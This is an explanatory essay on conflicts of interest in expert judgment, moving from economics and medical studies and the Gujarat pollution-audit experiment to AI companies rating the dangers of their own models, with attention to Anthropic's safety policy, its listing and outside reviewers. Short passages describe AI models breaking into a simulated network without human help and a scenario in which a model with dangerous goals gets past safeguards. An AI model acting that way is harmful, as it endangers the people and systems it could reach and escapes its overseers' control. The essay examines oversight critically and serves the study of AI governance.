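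The result depends on readers expecting this many conflicts. If they expected none, the loss of value equals the fall in trust, 28%. Economists may have a rough idea of how common conflicts are in their journals, but most of the public surely doesn't. The table's two columns are usually close because the researchers used a separate, lower *λ* for each type of conflict.

### Whether the discount matches the bias

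The survey shows how readers think a conflict affects a paper, which may differ from its actual effect. To check, Barrios and colleagues looked at papers on quantitative easing, in which central banks buy bonds to stimulate the economy. Every paper with a central bank author found a significant effect on output, compared with half of the other papers. The researchers calculated that a rational reader's trust should fall by 16% on learning that a paper has a central bank author. The closest case in their survey, an expert witness for the government, reduced trust by 14.5%.

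That match is less impressive than it looks. The researchers' calculation assumes that central bank authors convert half of their negative results into positive ones. But if all the central bank papers report an effect, the model implies that their authors convert every negative result. Trust should then fall by 26%, with the other figures unchanged, which would mean that the people surveyed reduced their trust too little.

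In medicine, by contrast, the evidence suggests that people discount conflicted research too much. Barrios and colleagues pooled 53 articles on industry sponsorship and found an odds ratio of 1.39 for a result that favours the sponsor. If half of independent studies report such a result, about 58% of sponsored ones do. In the model, that means turning 8 of every 50 negative results positive, which would make a sponsored study worth about 15% less than an independent one. People in the survey marked down papers with grants or consulting fees by more than twice that.

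The average also covers a wide range. The odds ratio was 1.26 for randomised trials and 22.4 for observational studies, in which researchers analyse what happened without assigning anyone to a treatment and have more choices to make. A reader who discounts every conflicted study by the same 35% will be too hard on most randomised trials and probably too easy on many observational studies. Readers have to check the methods to see how much freedom the researchers had.

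Experts may not act on the distrust they report. Barrios and colleagues found no significant difference in citations between economics papers with and without conflicts. They also cite a study by Leuz and colleagues, which found that disclosing industry ties made an article 7% to 16.5% less likely to appear on a list of important new research for family doctors. Citations are a poor measure of belief, since people also cite papers they doubt, but both results suggest a milder reaction than the survey does.

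### Patients, scientists and the public

A patient who hears about a conflict from her own doctor will probably follow the advice anyway, out of trust or awkwardness. Hospitals can remove much of the awkwardness by disclosing conflicts in writing before the appointment. In an experiment at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, researchers sent such a letter to some patients whose doctors received at least $20,000 from industry. Afterwards, 57% of those patients knew about the conflict. But among about 1,900 patients, those who were sent the letter trusted their doctors as much as those who weren't, and missed or cancelled no more appointments. Only 6% of the patients who remembered the letter said it had affected their opinion of the doctor. Changing doctors while ill is hard, and a patient who isn't going to change has good reason to keep trusting her doctor.

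Scientists are more likely to discount a result, and they can read the methods to decide how much. They are also better at noticing when a result goes against the author's interest. One description in the survey was of a paper on taxes and growth whose author had earlier written a book about the benefits of higher taxes. Economists' trust fell by 5% when the new paper agreed with the book and rose by 4% when it didn't. Scientists are most forgiving of colleagues in their own field, even though that is where they know most about how results can go wrong.

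The public's response is harder to predict because it depends largely on whether people notice the disclosure. Someone skimming a sponsored post may come away more impressed. People who consider the conflict tend to trust the research much less, by an average of 34% for the economics papers in the survey. They also seem to react more to the conflict itself than to what the author gains from the result. When Americans outside the profession learned about the book on taxes, their trust in the new paper fell by 19% whether the paper supported or contradicted the author's earlier view.

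## When experts with a stake remain accurate, and what reduces bias

A stake in the result doesn't always bias an expert's judgment. Film critics often work for a newspaper or magazine whose parent company also owns a film studio. News Corp, for example, owned the Wall Street Journal and 20th Century Fox, while Time Warner owned Time magazine and Warner Bros. A favorable review of a Fox film in the Journal would help News Corp, so a reader might expect the Journal's critics to be more lenient toward Fox films.

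DellaVigna and Hermle (2017), in *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?*, found no sign that outlets owned by News Corp or Time Warner favoured their own company's studio when its films were compared with similar ones. News Corp's outlets did give Fox films higher ratings than films from other studios, but Fox may simply make more of the kind of film those critics like. To separate bias from taste, the researchers used individual ratings from online platforms to match the studios' films with comparable ones. The resulting estimate was precise enough to rule out a bias of even one extra star, out of four, in every thirteen films.

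They also looked for subtler favouritism, but found no evidence that critics were kinder when a good review was worth more to the company, or that outlets reviewed their own studio's films mainly when those films were good. No single outlet or journalist stood out. An earlier version of the study, by DellaVigna and Alec Kennedy, had reported mild bias, according to the website Good Authority, so the result may depend on how researchers choose comparable films. The later version is still one of the most convincing null results on conflicts of interest, because it could have detected a very small effect.

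DellaVigna and Hermle discuss three possible explanations: the value of an outlet's reputation, the way conglomerates are organised, and the small gains from bias. All three are plausible, because readers can see the film and compare the review with dozens of others, the critic may gain nothing personally when a Fox film does well, and one generous review probably sells few tickets. The study is therefore good evidence against assuming that a corporate tie biases everyone who works under it, but weaker evidence about experts who own shares or collect fees.

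### Advisers who compete for clients

In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Cary Deck and Dustin Tracy changed the coin-jar experiment so that advisers had a reputation to protect. Advisers saw photographs of two jars, A and B, and estimated what each was worth. Clients looked at the ratings of two advisers, chose one, read that adviser's estimates and picked a jar. An adviser earned 75 cents for each client who chose her, and another 50 cents if the client picked jar A. The client then learned the exact value of the chosen jar and the value of the other to within $2, and rated the adviser from one to five stars. Advisers started over with no ratings three times during the 29-round game.

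Most jars appeared as jar A in one round and jar B in another, so the researchers could check whether advisers valued the same jar more highly when it carried the bonus. Advisers valued a jar about 52 cents higher if it carried the bonus and clients knew about the bonus, but showed no such bias when clients didn't know.

Competition therefore seems to have kept advisers honest until they had to disclose the conflict. Clients chose by reputation, since an extra star raised an adviser's chance of being picked by about 32 percentage points. But they hardly lowered their ratings for the bias that came with disclosure. Advisers averaged 3.4 stars with disclosure and 3.5 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Given the same pair of estimates, clients who knew about the bonus were also more likely to pick the jar that paid the adviser. Deck and Tracy suggest that clients didn't fully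 grasp what the conflict implied and wanted to help the adviser earn more, which resembles the reaction in the die-roll experiments.

With only 18 advisers in each condition, the experiment could have missed a slight bias when the conflict was hidden. The stake was also small compared with the value of a good reputation, because advisers earned most of their money by being chosen. Deck and Tracy acknowledge that a larger conflict, or less information about how the advice turned out, might change the result. On the other hand, 52 cents is only about 3% of the average jar's value. Advisers in the original coin-jar study, who had no reputation to lose and more to gain, exaggerated far more.

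### Feedback, penalties and provable lies

Disclosure did reduce bias in two other experiments. In Church and Kuang (2009), it did so when clients could penalise advisers for bad advice. In Koch and Schmidt (2010), it did so when clients received feedback and advisers could build a reputation.

Cain and Banker reply that both experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew the true value lay within a very narrow range, and many gave figures outside it. Suppose an adviser knows a number is between 40 and 45 but says it is 60. Once the client learns the true number, they can tell that the adviser lied, and they can see why from a note about the adviser's pay. In the original coin-jar study the range was $10 to $30, so an adviser who said $24 might have been giving an honest estimate.

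The penalties in Church and Kuang's experiment were just as reliable. If a client chose to use them, the system automatically punished any adviser who had given false advice, even if the client hadn't noticed the lie. Church and Kuang concede that outside the laboratory it may be hard to tell whether bad advice came from bias or bad luck, which would weaken the threat of a penalty.

Cain and Banker make a related criticism of Sah's experiments on professional norms. In some of them, the medical advisers knew which option was better for the patient so, unlike the financial advisers, they had no innocent excuse for recommending the worse one. Either the medical setting or the missing excuse could explain why the medical advice was less biased. When Sah removed the excuse from both settings, medical norms still helped, but Cain and Banker say this shows only that disclosure can reduce deliberate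 lying.

Feedback can still be useful even though most conflicted experts will never be caught in a provable lie, since most aren't lying. Deck and Tracy's jars were hard to value, and people with no stake guessed about $3 too low on average. Any adviser could plausibly have believed her own estimates, yet those with a hidden conflict showed no bias. A client who learns that a valuer's figures are regularly 20% too high can also go elsewhere without knowing whether the valuer is dishonest or mistaken.

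It matters more whether the client gets feedback soon and often enough to notice a pattern. The original coin-jar and house-price experiments gave people little chance to notice one.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Competition for clients can also make bias worse when the client is the one being inspected. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must submit a yearly report by an outside auditor who measures their pollution. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, so auditors known for leniency attract more business.

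The High Court of Gujarat set up the audit system in 1996 with several safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and fresh certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit that would have cost roughly $800 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

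Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, persuaded the regulator to try something else. They took all 473 factories subject to these audits in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half of them for a new arrangement, which lasted two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
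- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of these factories, without warning the auditors that they might. The researchers could then compare the pollution auditors reported with the actual pollution under both arrangements.

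| | Factory hires the auditor | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings in the same band | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' readings minus engineers' readings, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

("Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.)

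Where factories hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers put the figure at 59%. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

Average reported pollution rose by 0.10 standard deviations over the two years. When the researchers compared the same audit firms under both arrangements, the increase was 0.13 standard deviations. The readings varied so widely that, for one common measure of water pollution, an increase of that size equals 89% of the legal limit.

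About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured actual pollution at both groups of factories and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new arrangement. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could be due to chance. The size of the drop also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

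The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. These factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator responded more harshly to higher readings. Closure warnings and orders to cut off the power made up less than 10% of its actions when a reading was under one and a half times the limit, and more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

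### Why the payment arrangement was the likely cause

In most studies of doctors, scientists and committee members, the people with a stake may have held their views before anyone paid them. That can't explain the Gujarat results, because the researchers chose the factories at random. They also had independent measurements that showed which reports were wrong.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the central fund paid it than when the factory did. Its competence and integrity can't have differed much between the two jobs, so the difference must have come mostly from the arrangement. Comparing these firms' readings with the engineers' showed a difference in the same direction, but the estimate was less precise and could be due to chance.

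This is among the best causal evidence that letting the inspected party choose and pay the inspector produces bias. It doesn't show that independent payment would have been enough by itself, because the researchers introduced the changes together. The timing gives some clues about the effects of individual changes. Auditors reported higher pollution from the first season, before anyone earned a bonus for accuracy. When the bonus began, reported pollution rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other factories and the earlier trend.

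Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the audit reform depended on each other. An auditor could have taken the higher fee and carried on as before if no one had repeated the measurements, and a reputation for leniency would still have brought in work if auditors had not been randomly assigned.

Many of the Gujarat auditors must also have known that their figures were false, because the readings clustered just under the legal limit and the fees were often too low to pay for real measurements. This was mostly corruption, so the experiment is weaker evidence about self-serving bias. Still, there is reason to think a similar reform would help with sincere bias too. An auditor whose income doesn't depend on the factory has less reason to interpret results in its favor, and a second measurement can reveal honest mistakes as well as deliberate false reports.

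Pollution is unusually easy to check because a second engineer can sample the same pipe ten days later, whereas nobody can check an accountant's valuation of a football team so directly. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their results cover only two years, and that the people who repeat the measurements might eventually start colluding with the auditors. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300.

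They knew of no other market in which someone other than the inspected party hires the auditor. They suggest that assignments of more than one year may work better in financial auditing, where auditors need time to learn a client's books.

### Remedies other than disclosure

Medical researchers have studied conflicts of interest more than almost anyone, but they have rarely tested remedies of this kind. In *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest*, Graham and colleagues (2025) searched for studies published from 2009 to August 2023 on policies about industry funding and conflicts of interest in biomedical research. They found 81, nearly all about disclosure.

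Only 16 of these papers examined a policy's effects. In one of them, American obstetricians and gynaecologists said that doctors should discount a drug's claimed benefits if the researcher had a conflict, but they didn't discount them in a randomised simulation. In 34 of the papers, researchers surveyed which journals or institutions had a policy. In 19 they checked whether authors had made the required disclosures, and in 16 they compared disclosures with other records, such as payment databases. The share of disclosures that fully matched those records ranged from 1% to 94%, depending on the study.

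Graham and colleagues conclude that disclosure isn't a particularly effective way to reduce bias, and that more surveys of which journals require it are unnecessary. They also point out that researchers seldom distinguish conflicts by type, size, duration or degree of sponsor control. A hospital that bans consulting fees above a certain sum but allows research grants therefore has little evidence that it has set its limits in the right place.

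To pay for studies of other remedies, Graham and colleagues suggest that more countries could copy Italy, which taxes drug companies to fund research in the public interest. Like the central fund in Gujarat, such a tax puts some distance between the people doing the work and the companies that pay for it. The review gives no evidence on whether this makes results more accurate. It covers only biomedical research in English, so it leaves out the Gujarat experiment and may miss other useful work outside biomedicine.

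Some evidence supports three other remedies. Prescribing changed modestly after hospitals restricted sales visits, the sponsorship effect was smaller in drug trials registered in advance, and disclosure led some advisers to turn down conflicts they could avoid.

### Conditions that reduce or increase bias

The table below draws on these studies and the earlier experiments. The rows on payment and re-checking are based mainly on the Gujarat study, where researchers tested the two together, and the entries on slow feedback and one-off judgments are partly inferred. Most expert work involves a mix of these conditions, but forecasts of an AI catastrophe are made mostly under those that increase bias.

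| | Bias tends to shrink when | Bias tends to grow when | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Clients soon see how good the advice was | Results take years or are hard to interpret | *Keeping a Clean Reputation*; Cain and Banker on earlier experiments |
| Repetition | The expert makes many similar judgments and keeps a reputation between them | The judgment is a one-off | *Keeping a Clean Reputation* |
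| Rival sources | People who rely on the advice can compare it with unbiased advice | The party under inspection can shop around for a lenient expert | Experiments with a second adviser; Duflo and colleagues |
| Payment | An independent fund pays, whatever the finding | The party under inspection chooses and pays the expert | Duflo and colleagues |
| Re-checking | Someone independent repeats the measurement without warning | Outsiders lack the access or the means to check | Duflo and colleagues |

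## AI companies' assessments of their own models

An AI company's executives judge how dangerous its models are, and they also gain when those models sell. Outsiders had little solid information about how much they gained until 19 November 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public.

### What the leaders stand to gain

Anthropic's seven co-founders each owned about 240 million shares after the listing. Each stake was worth roughly $20 billion at the next day's price of about $85, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*. The seven include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president and chair of the board. In October, before the listing, Lichtenberg (2026) had put each co-founder's worth at $14 billion, in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion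 already*.

Quiroz-Gutierrez put the whole company's value at about $1.1 trillion, but a day earlier the Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), had put it at roughly $1.75 trillion. A fall in the share price explains only part of that gap. The figure for each founder is more reliable because it depends only on a share count and a price.

The founders sold about 1.4% of their shares in the offering, for $280 million each, so nearly all of this wealth still depends on the share price. A one-dollar change in that price moves each founder's wealth by about $240 million. When the price fell from about $97 at the end of the first day to $85 the next afternoon, each founder lost nearly $3 billion on paper.

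All seven have pledged to give 80% of their shares to philanthropic causes, but the pledges aren't legally binding. A founder who kept the pledge would still have about $4 billion at that price. The pledge may also reduce the conflict less than it seems to, because a founder who plans to give away $16 billion has a charitable reason to want the share price to rise.

AI companies lose revenue when their models fall behind those of rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) links slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with others, though revenue still grew by 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion. An executive who delays a model for more testing can therefore expect the delay to reduce the company's revenue.

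According to *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI was also preparing to go public in September 2026, at a valuation in the trillions. A private company doesn't have to publish what its executives own, so the public knows less about their stakes. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, but the company has restructured since then. Even without shares, his power and reputation depend on its success. Google's interests are more mixed, because it builds its own models but also owns shares in Anthropic. Its stake and Amazon's are together worth about $316 billion.

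A catastrophe would make these shares worthless, which gives leaders a strong reason to be careful. But a release brings in money within months, while a catastrophe is uncertain, may be years away, and would harm everyone.

### What the prospectus reveals

Anthropic's prospectus, which it had to file before selling shares, shows how many shares each founder owns. The founders hold a minority of the shares but control 50.1% of the votes.

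In Mowshowitz's reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Under Anthropic's safety rules, the same ability counts as a danger once it speeds up progress enough. An executive who judges whether the company has reached that point is judging whether its main business strategy has become a safety problem.

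Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus plays down the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Investors can see almost exactly how much the founders' stake is worth, but not how much it affects anyone's judgment.

### Who writes the rules and who applies them

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets out which capabilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do when they appear. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

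Every three to six months, Anthropic's staff draft a Risk Report on its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then "make the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. In 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, who, like the chief executive, is one of its seven founders. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hear about the decision afterwards. The company needs their approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models make the added risk small.

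The policy is much stricter about outside reviewers. Neither they nor their managers may have any financial interest in Anthropic. A family or romantic relationship with anyone at Anthropic also disqualifies a reviewer. The policy has no such rule for the two people who make the decision, and one would be nearly impossible while the founders run the company.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides the work in a similar way. An internal group of experts reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them during development too.

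### The February 2026 revision

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, regardless of what other companies did. The policy now separates what the company plans to do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

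This is a serious argument, and a company that doubts it would keep a promise is right to withdraw the promise. But every company can make the same argument about the others, and the people who decide whether it applies benefit if it does. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. When the evidence is unclear, as it often will be, that promise doesn't apply. OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

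The revision may make the ratings more honest, though nobody has tested this. If crossing a threshold forces a company to stop, its leaders have a strong reason to conclude that they haven't crossed it. Now that the consequences are weaker, they can more easily admit crossing one, but the admission also requires less of the company.

### From tests to release

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and blocks some requests about biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser restrictions and is available only to vetted users. The table traces the release decision, using the policy and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of the model.

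| Step | What happened | Who decides | What calls for judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May and its threshold for automated AI research in July | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose, board approves | Where to draw the line |
| Tests | Anthropic's staff tested the model, and the nonprofit METR tested its research abilities | Anthropic chooses its own tests | Which tests count, and how hard to push the model |
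| Rating | Able to help a novice make a known weapon, but not to replace the rare experts needed for a new one; low risk from automated research; low risk from misalignment, up from "very low" | Staff assess, and the two executives have the final say | How much doubt is acceptable |
| Safeguards | Same biological safeguards as the previous Fable; cybersecurity filters with fewer false alarms | Anthropic | How many legitimate customers to block |
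| Release | Fable for everyone, Mythos for vetted users | The same two executives | Whether the benefits justify the remaining risk |

Anthropic pays the staff who run most of the tests on its models. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some of them have given it free access to models. Anthropic's policy for formal reviews of its Risk Reports allows reviewers to earn some of their income from AI companies, as long as they don't depend on those companies entirely.

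In 2024, Anthropic stopped choosing its tests in advance because predefined tests may miss new risks and its best tests change quickly. That is reasonable in a field that moves this fast, but it removes the protection that advance registration gives drug trials, since a team that chooses its tests as it goes can sincerely come to prefer the reassuring ones.

The judgment about new weapons came "with some uncertainty". An executive keen to release the model might accept that, while one who gained from delay might ask for another month of tests, and either could defend the choice.

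Safeguards pose a different problem, because the people setting the filters get much better feedback about being too strict than about being too lax. A customer whose harmless request is blocked complains at once, but the company may never learn about a dangerous request that gets through. To its credit, Anthropic reported that it was accepting a wider safety margin on cybersecurity and would keep blocking some harmless requests. It also raised its own estimate of the risk from misalignment, citing recent incidents, which is the opposite of what simple self-interest would predict.

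Small biases can also compound across a series of judgments. The misalignment argument in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims, many of them judgments such as "unlikely" or "somewhat likely". Suppose, in a simpler case, that a disaster requires a model to have dangerous goals, act on them, and get past the safeguards. If the true chance of each step is 15%, given the steps before it, the overall chance is about 0.34%. An assessor who leans slightly towards reassurance and puts each at 10% will get 0.1%, which is about 70% too low, even though no single estimate looks unreasonable.

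Anthropic also assesses its own progress. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders in its reward programme do. It ran the comparison and declared the goal met in October 2026, almost three months early. Comparing itself with outsiders was a better test than opinion alone, but Anthropic chose the goal, designed the comparison and judged the result.

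### A threshold that depends on a forecast

The threshold for automated AI research leaves the most room for judgment. Anthropic considers it met if either its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI and automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase.

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), which a company on this baseline would have to achieve in one year. To apply the rule, someone has to estimate how fast AI would have improved without AI's help, which nobody can observe, and predict whether progress will speed up further.

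Anthropic narrowed this threshold on 8 July 2026. It no longer counts as met if overall progress is steady, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. The company says the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, not steady progress. This reasoning is coherent, but a person with a stake in staying below the threshold would also find it persuasive, and Anthropic made the change when it was close to meeting it.

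In its August report, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators showed progress speeding up "by less than a factor of 2". Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures. Anthropic's statement was true, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to 2. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

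On 9 November Anthropic released the next version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026) and judged, though with uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day it amended its prospectus to say that the company had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other is about where the company is heading. He found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website.

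Self-interest could explain the timing, nine days before the listing. A company that cared only about its share price might have preferred to wait until after the listing, but investors can sue companies that leave important risks out of a prospectus, so disclosure may have been safer. Outsiders still can't check the determination properly, because Anthropic has withheld some of its forecasts for future models, saying they could help other developers.

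### Company ratings and outside findings

Outside evaluators sometimes agree with the companies. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cybersecurity risk rating, "Critical". The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model and a later version, and reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, since nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's rating. Anthropic reported that METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 were consistent with its own rating of the model for automated research.

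METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, the reviewers wrote that they did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. The risk may still have been very low, but the criticism suggests that people inside the company were satisfied with a weaker argument than outsiders were, as one would expect if they held a welcome conclusion to a lower standard.

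Other critics work only from the published material. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accused Anthropic of gaslighting readers about automated research in the documents for its November model. His reading is a useful check on the argument, but he had no test results of his own to compare with the company's.

Agreement is clearest on whether a model can break into a network, which a test can settle. People disagree about the pace of research and the strength of an argument, which require interpreting the evidence. Still, a few cases can't establish a pattern, especially since critics may be more likely to publish when they disagree.

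METR's review of the August report came out on 5 November, two months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. An outside review published after a release can embarrass the company or influence its next report, but it can't change the decision to release the model.

### What a proper comparison would need

Researchers have studied thousands of drug trials, but no study of similar size compares AI companies' ratings of their own models with independent ones. Nobody therefore knows whether the companies' ratings are biased in their own favour, or by how much.

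To find out whether financial interests bias companies' assessments of their own models, researchers would need many cases in which a company and an independent group rated the same version of a model on the same question, with the same access. Each would have to record its rating before seeing the other's. The researchers would also need a list of every assessment started, including those that a company stopped or kept private, because selective publication could hide the bias, as it does in drug research.

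The number of disagreements matters most. If companies and outsiders were equally likely to give the milder rating, the company would give it in all of three disagreements one time in eight, and in at least nine out of ten about one time in ninety. A pattern that consistent would be hard to dismiss as chance, but it wouldn't show who was right. Company staff know their models better, and some outside groups may have reasons to sound alarmed. Mills reports the opposite worry, that some evaluators are too close to the industry and that the field shares a small pool of funders.

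Random assignment would help separate these explanations, as it did in the Gujarat pollution audits. A study could randomly assign evaluators to models, with a central fund paying some evaluators and AI companies paying the others. It should start with capabilities that someone can test again, such as breaking into a network, because nobody can repeat a measurement of the chance of a catastrophe.

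### Proposals for independent auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outside auditors should check companies' safety claims using confidential information, including training methods, governance records and interviews with staff. They describe four levels of assurance, the first of which matches the best current practice. The second relies less on what the company tells the auditor, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

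To keep auditors independent, they propose four main safeguards:

- Auditors must disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard terms of engagement stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.
- People moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, wait for a cooling-off period.
- Someone urgently looks for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

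The paper's summary doesn't mention equity specifically, though a rule on financial relationships would cover it. Anthropic bars reviewers from having any financial interest, which goes further than requiring disclosure. People also disagree publicly about whether risk assessors inside AI companies should hold equity at all. Equity rewards them for growth they may have to stop, but a ban could drive away those who know the models best.

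Evidence from other fields suggests that the proposals on payment and on shopping for auditors are more promising than the one on disclosure, but Brundage and colleagues leave payment the most open. Several of the paper's authors also have a conflict of interest, because they work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from a bigger market for audits. This is a reason to look closely at the details of the scheme.

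At the highest level of assurance, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but not sincere bias. Another of the proposals deals with that bias better by having auditors choose their own measures and criteria instead of checking the ones the company picked.

None of this forces a company to act on what the auditors find. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors based inside the company pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it would automatically stop until they could. The company would commit to this in advance, so its leaders would have less room to dismiss a failure as a release date approached.

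Auditors who work inside a company see far more than those who only read its reports, but they may grow loyal to the people they are checking. Paying these auditors from an outside fund would not remove that loyalty, so they would probably need to rotate between companies as well.

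## AI company leaders' public statements about catastrophic risk

Research on drugs and tobacco suggests that people who profit from a product tend to understate its dangers. Yet in September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said that America's most advanced AI models were dangerous. They wanted governments to regulate the models and independent testers to examine them before release, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

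In 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Amodei's estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 10–25%, and that of Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, as 10–30%. These figures are second-hand, and some people who give such estimates mean extinction, while others mean a permanent loss of human control.

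Commentators interpret the warnings in three ways. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (2024), suggests that commercial pressure leads company leaders to understate the risk, and that they would sound more worried if they had less to lose. Ann Coulter, in *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* (2026), argues by contrast that AI companies benefit from alarm. Scott Alexander, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), argues that the leaders mean what they say, which would mean their warnings go against their own interests.

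A sincere warning can still be a biased one, since a stake can push a leader's honest estimate of the risk up or down.

### Leaders who play down the danger

In late 2024, Lovely could find only one current head of a big technology company, Musk, who said outright that AI threatened humanity's existence. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms at the time. If talk of extinction helped these companies, we would expect their leaders to talk about it often.

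Most of the others dismissed the idea or avoided it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the worry overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it. Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, called concern about extinction "complete B.S.", according to a record kept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

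Lovely also recounts a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting and tried to get him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. If the story is accurate, Zuckerberg had a commercial motive for playing down the risk, though he may also have believed that Musk was wrong.

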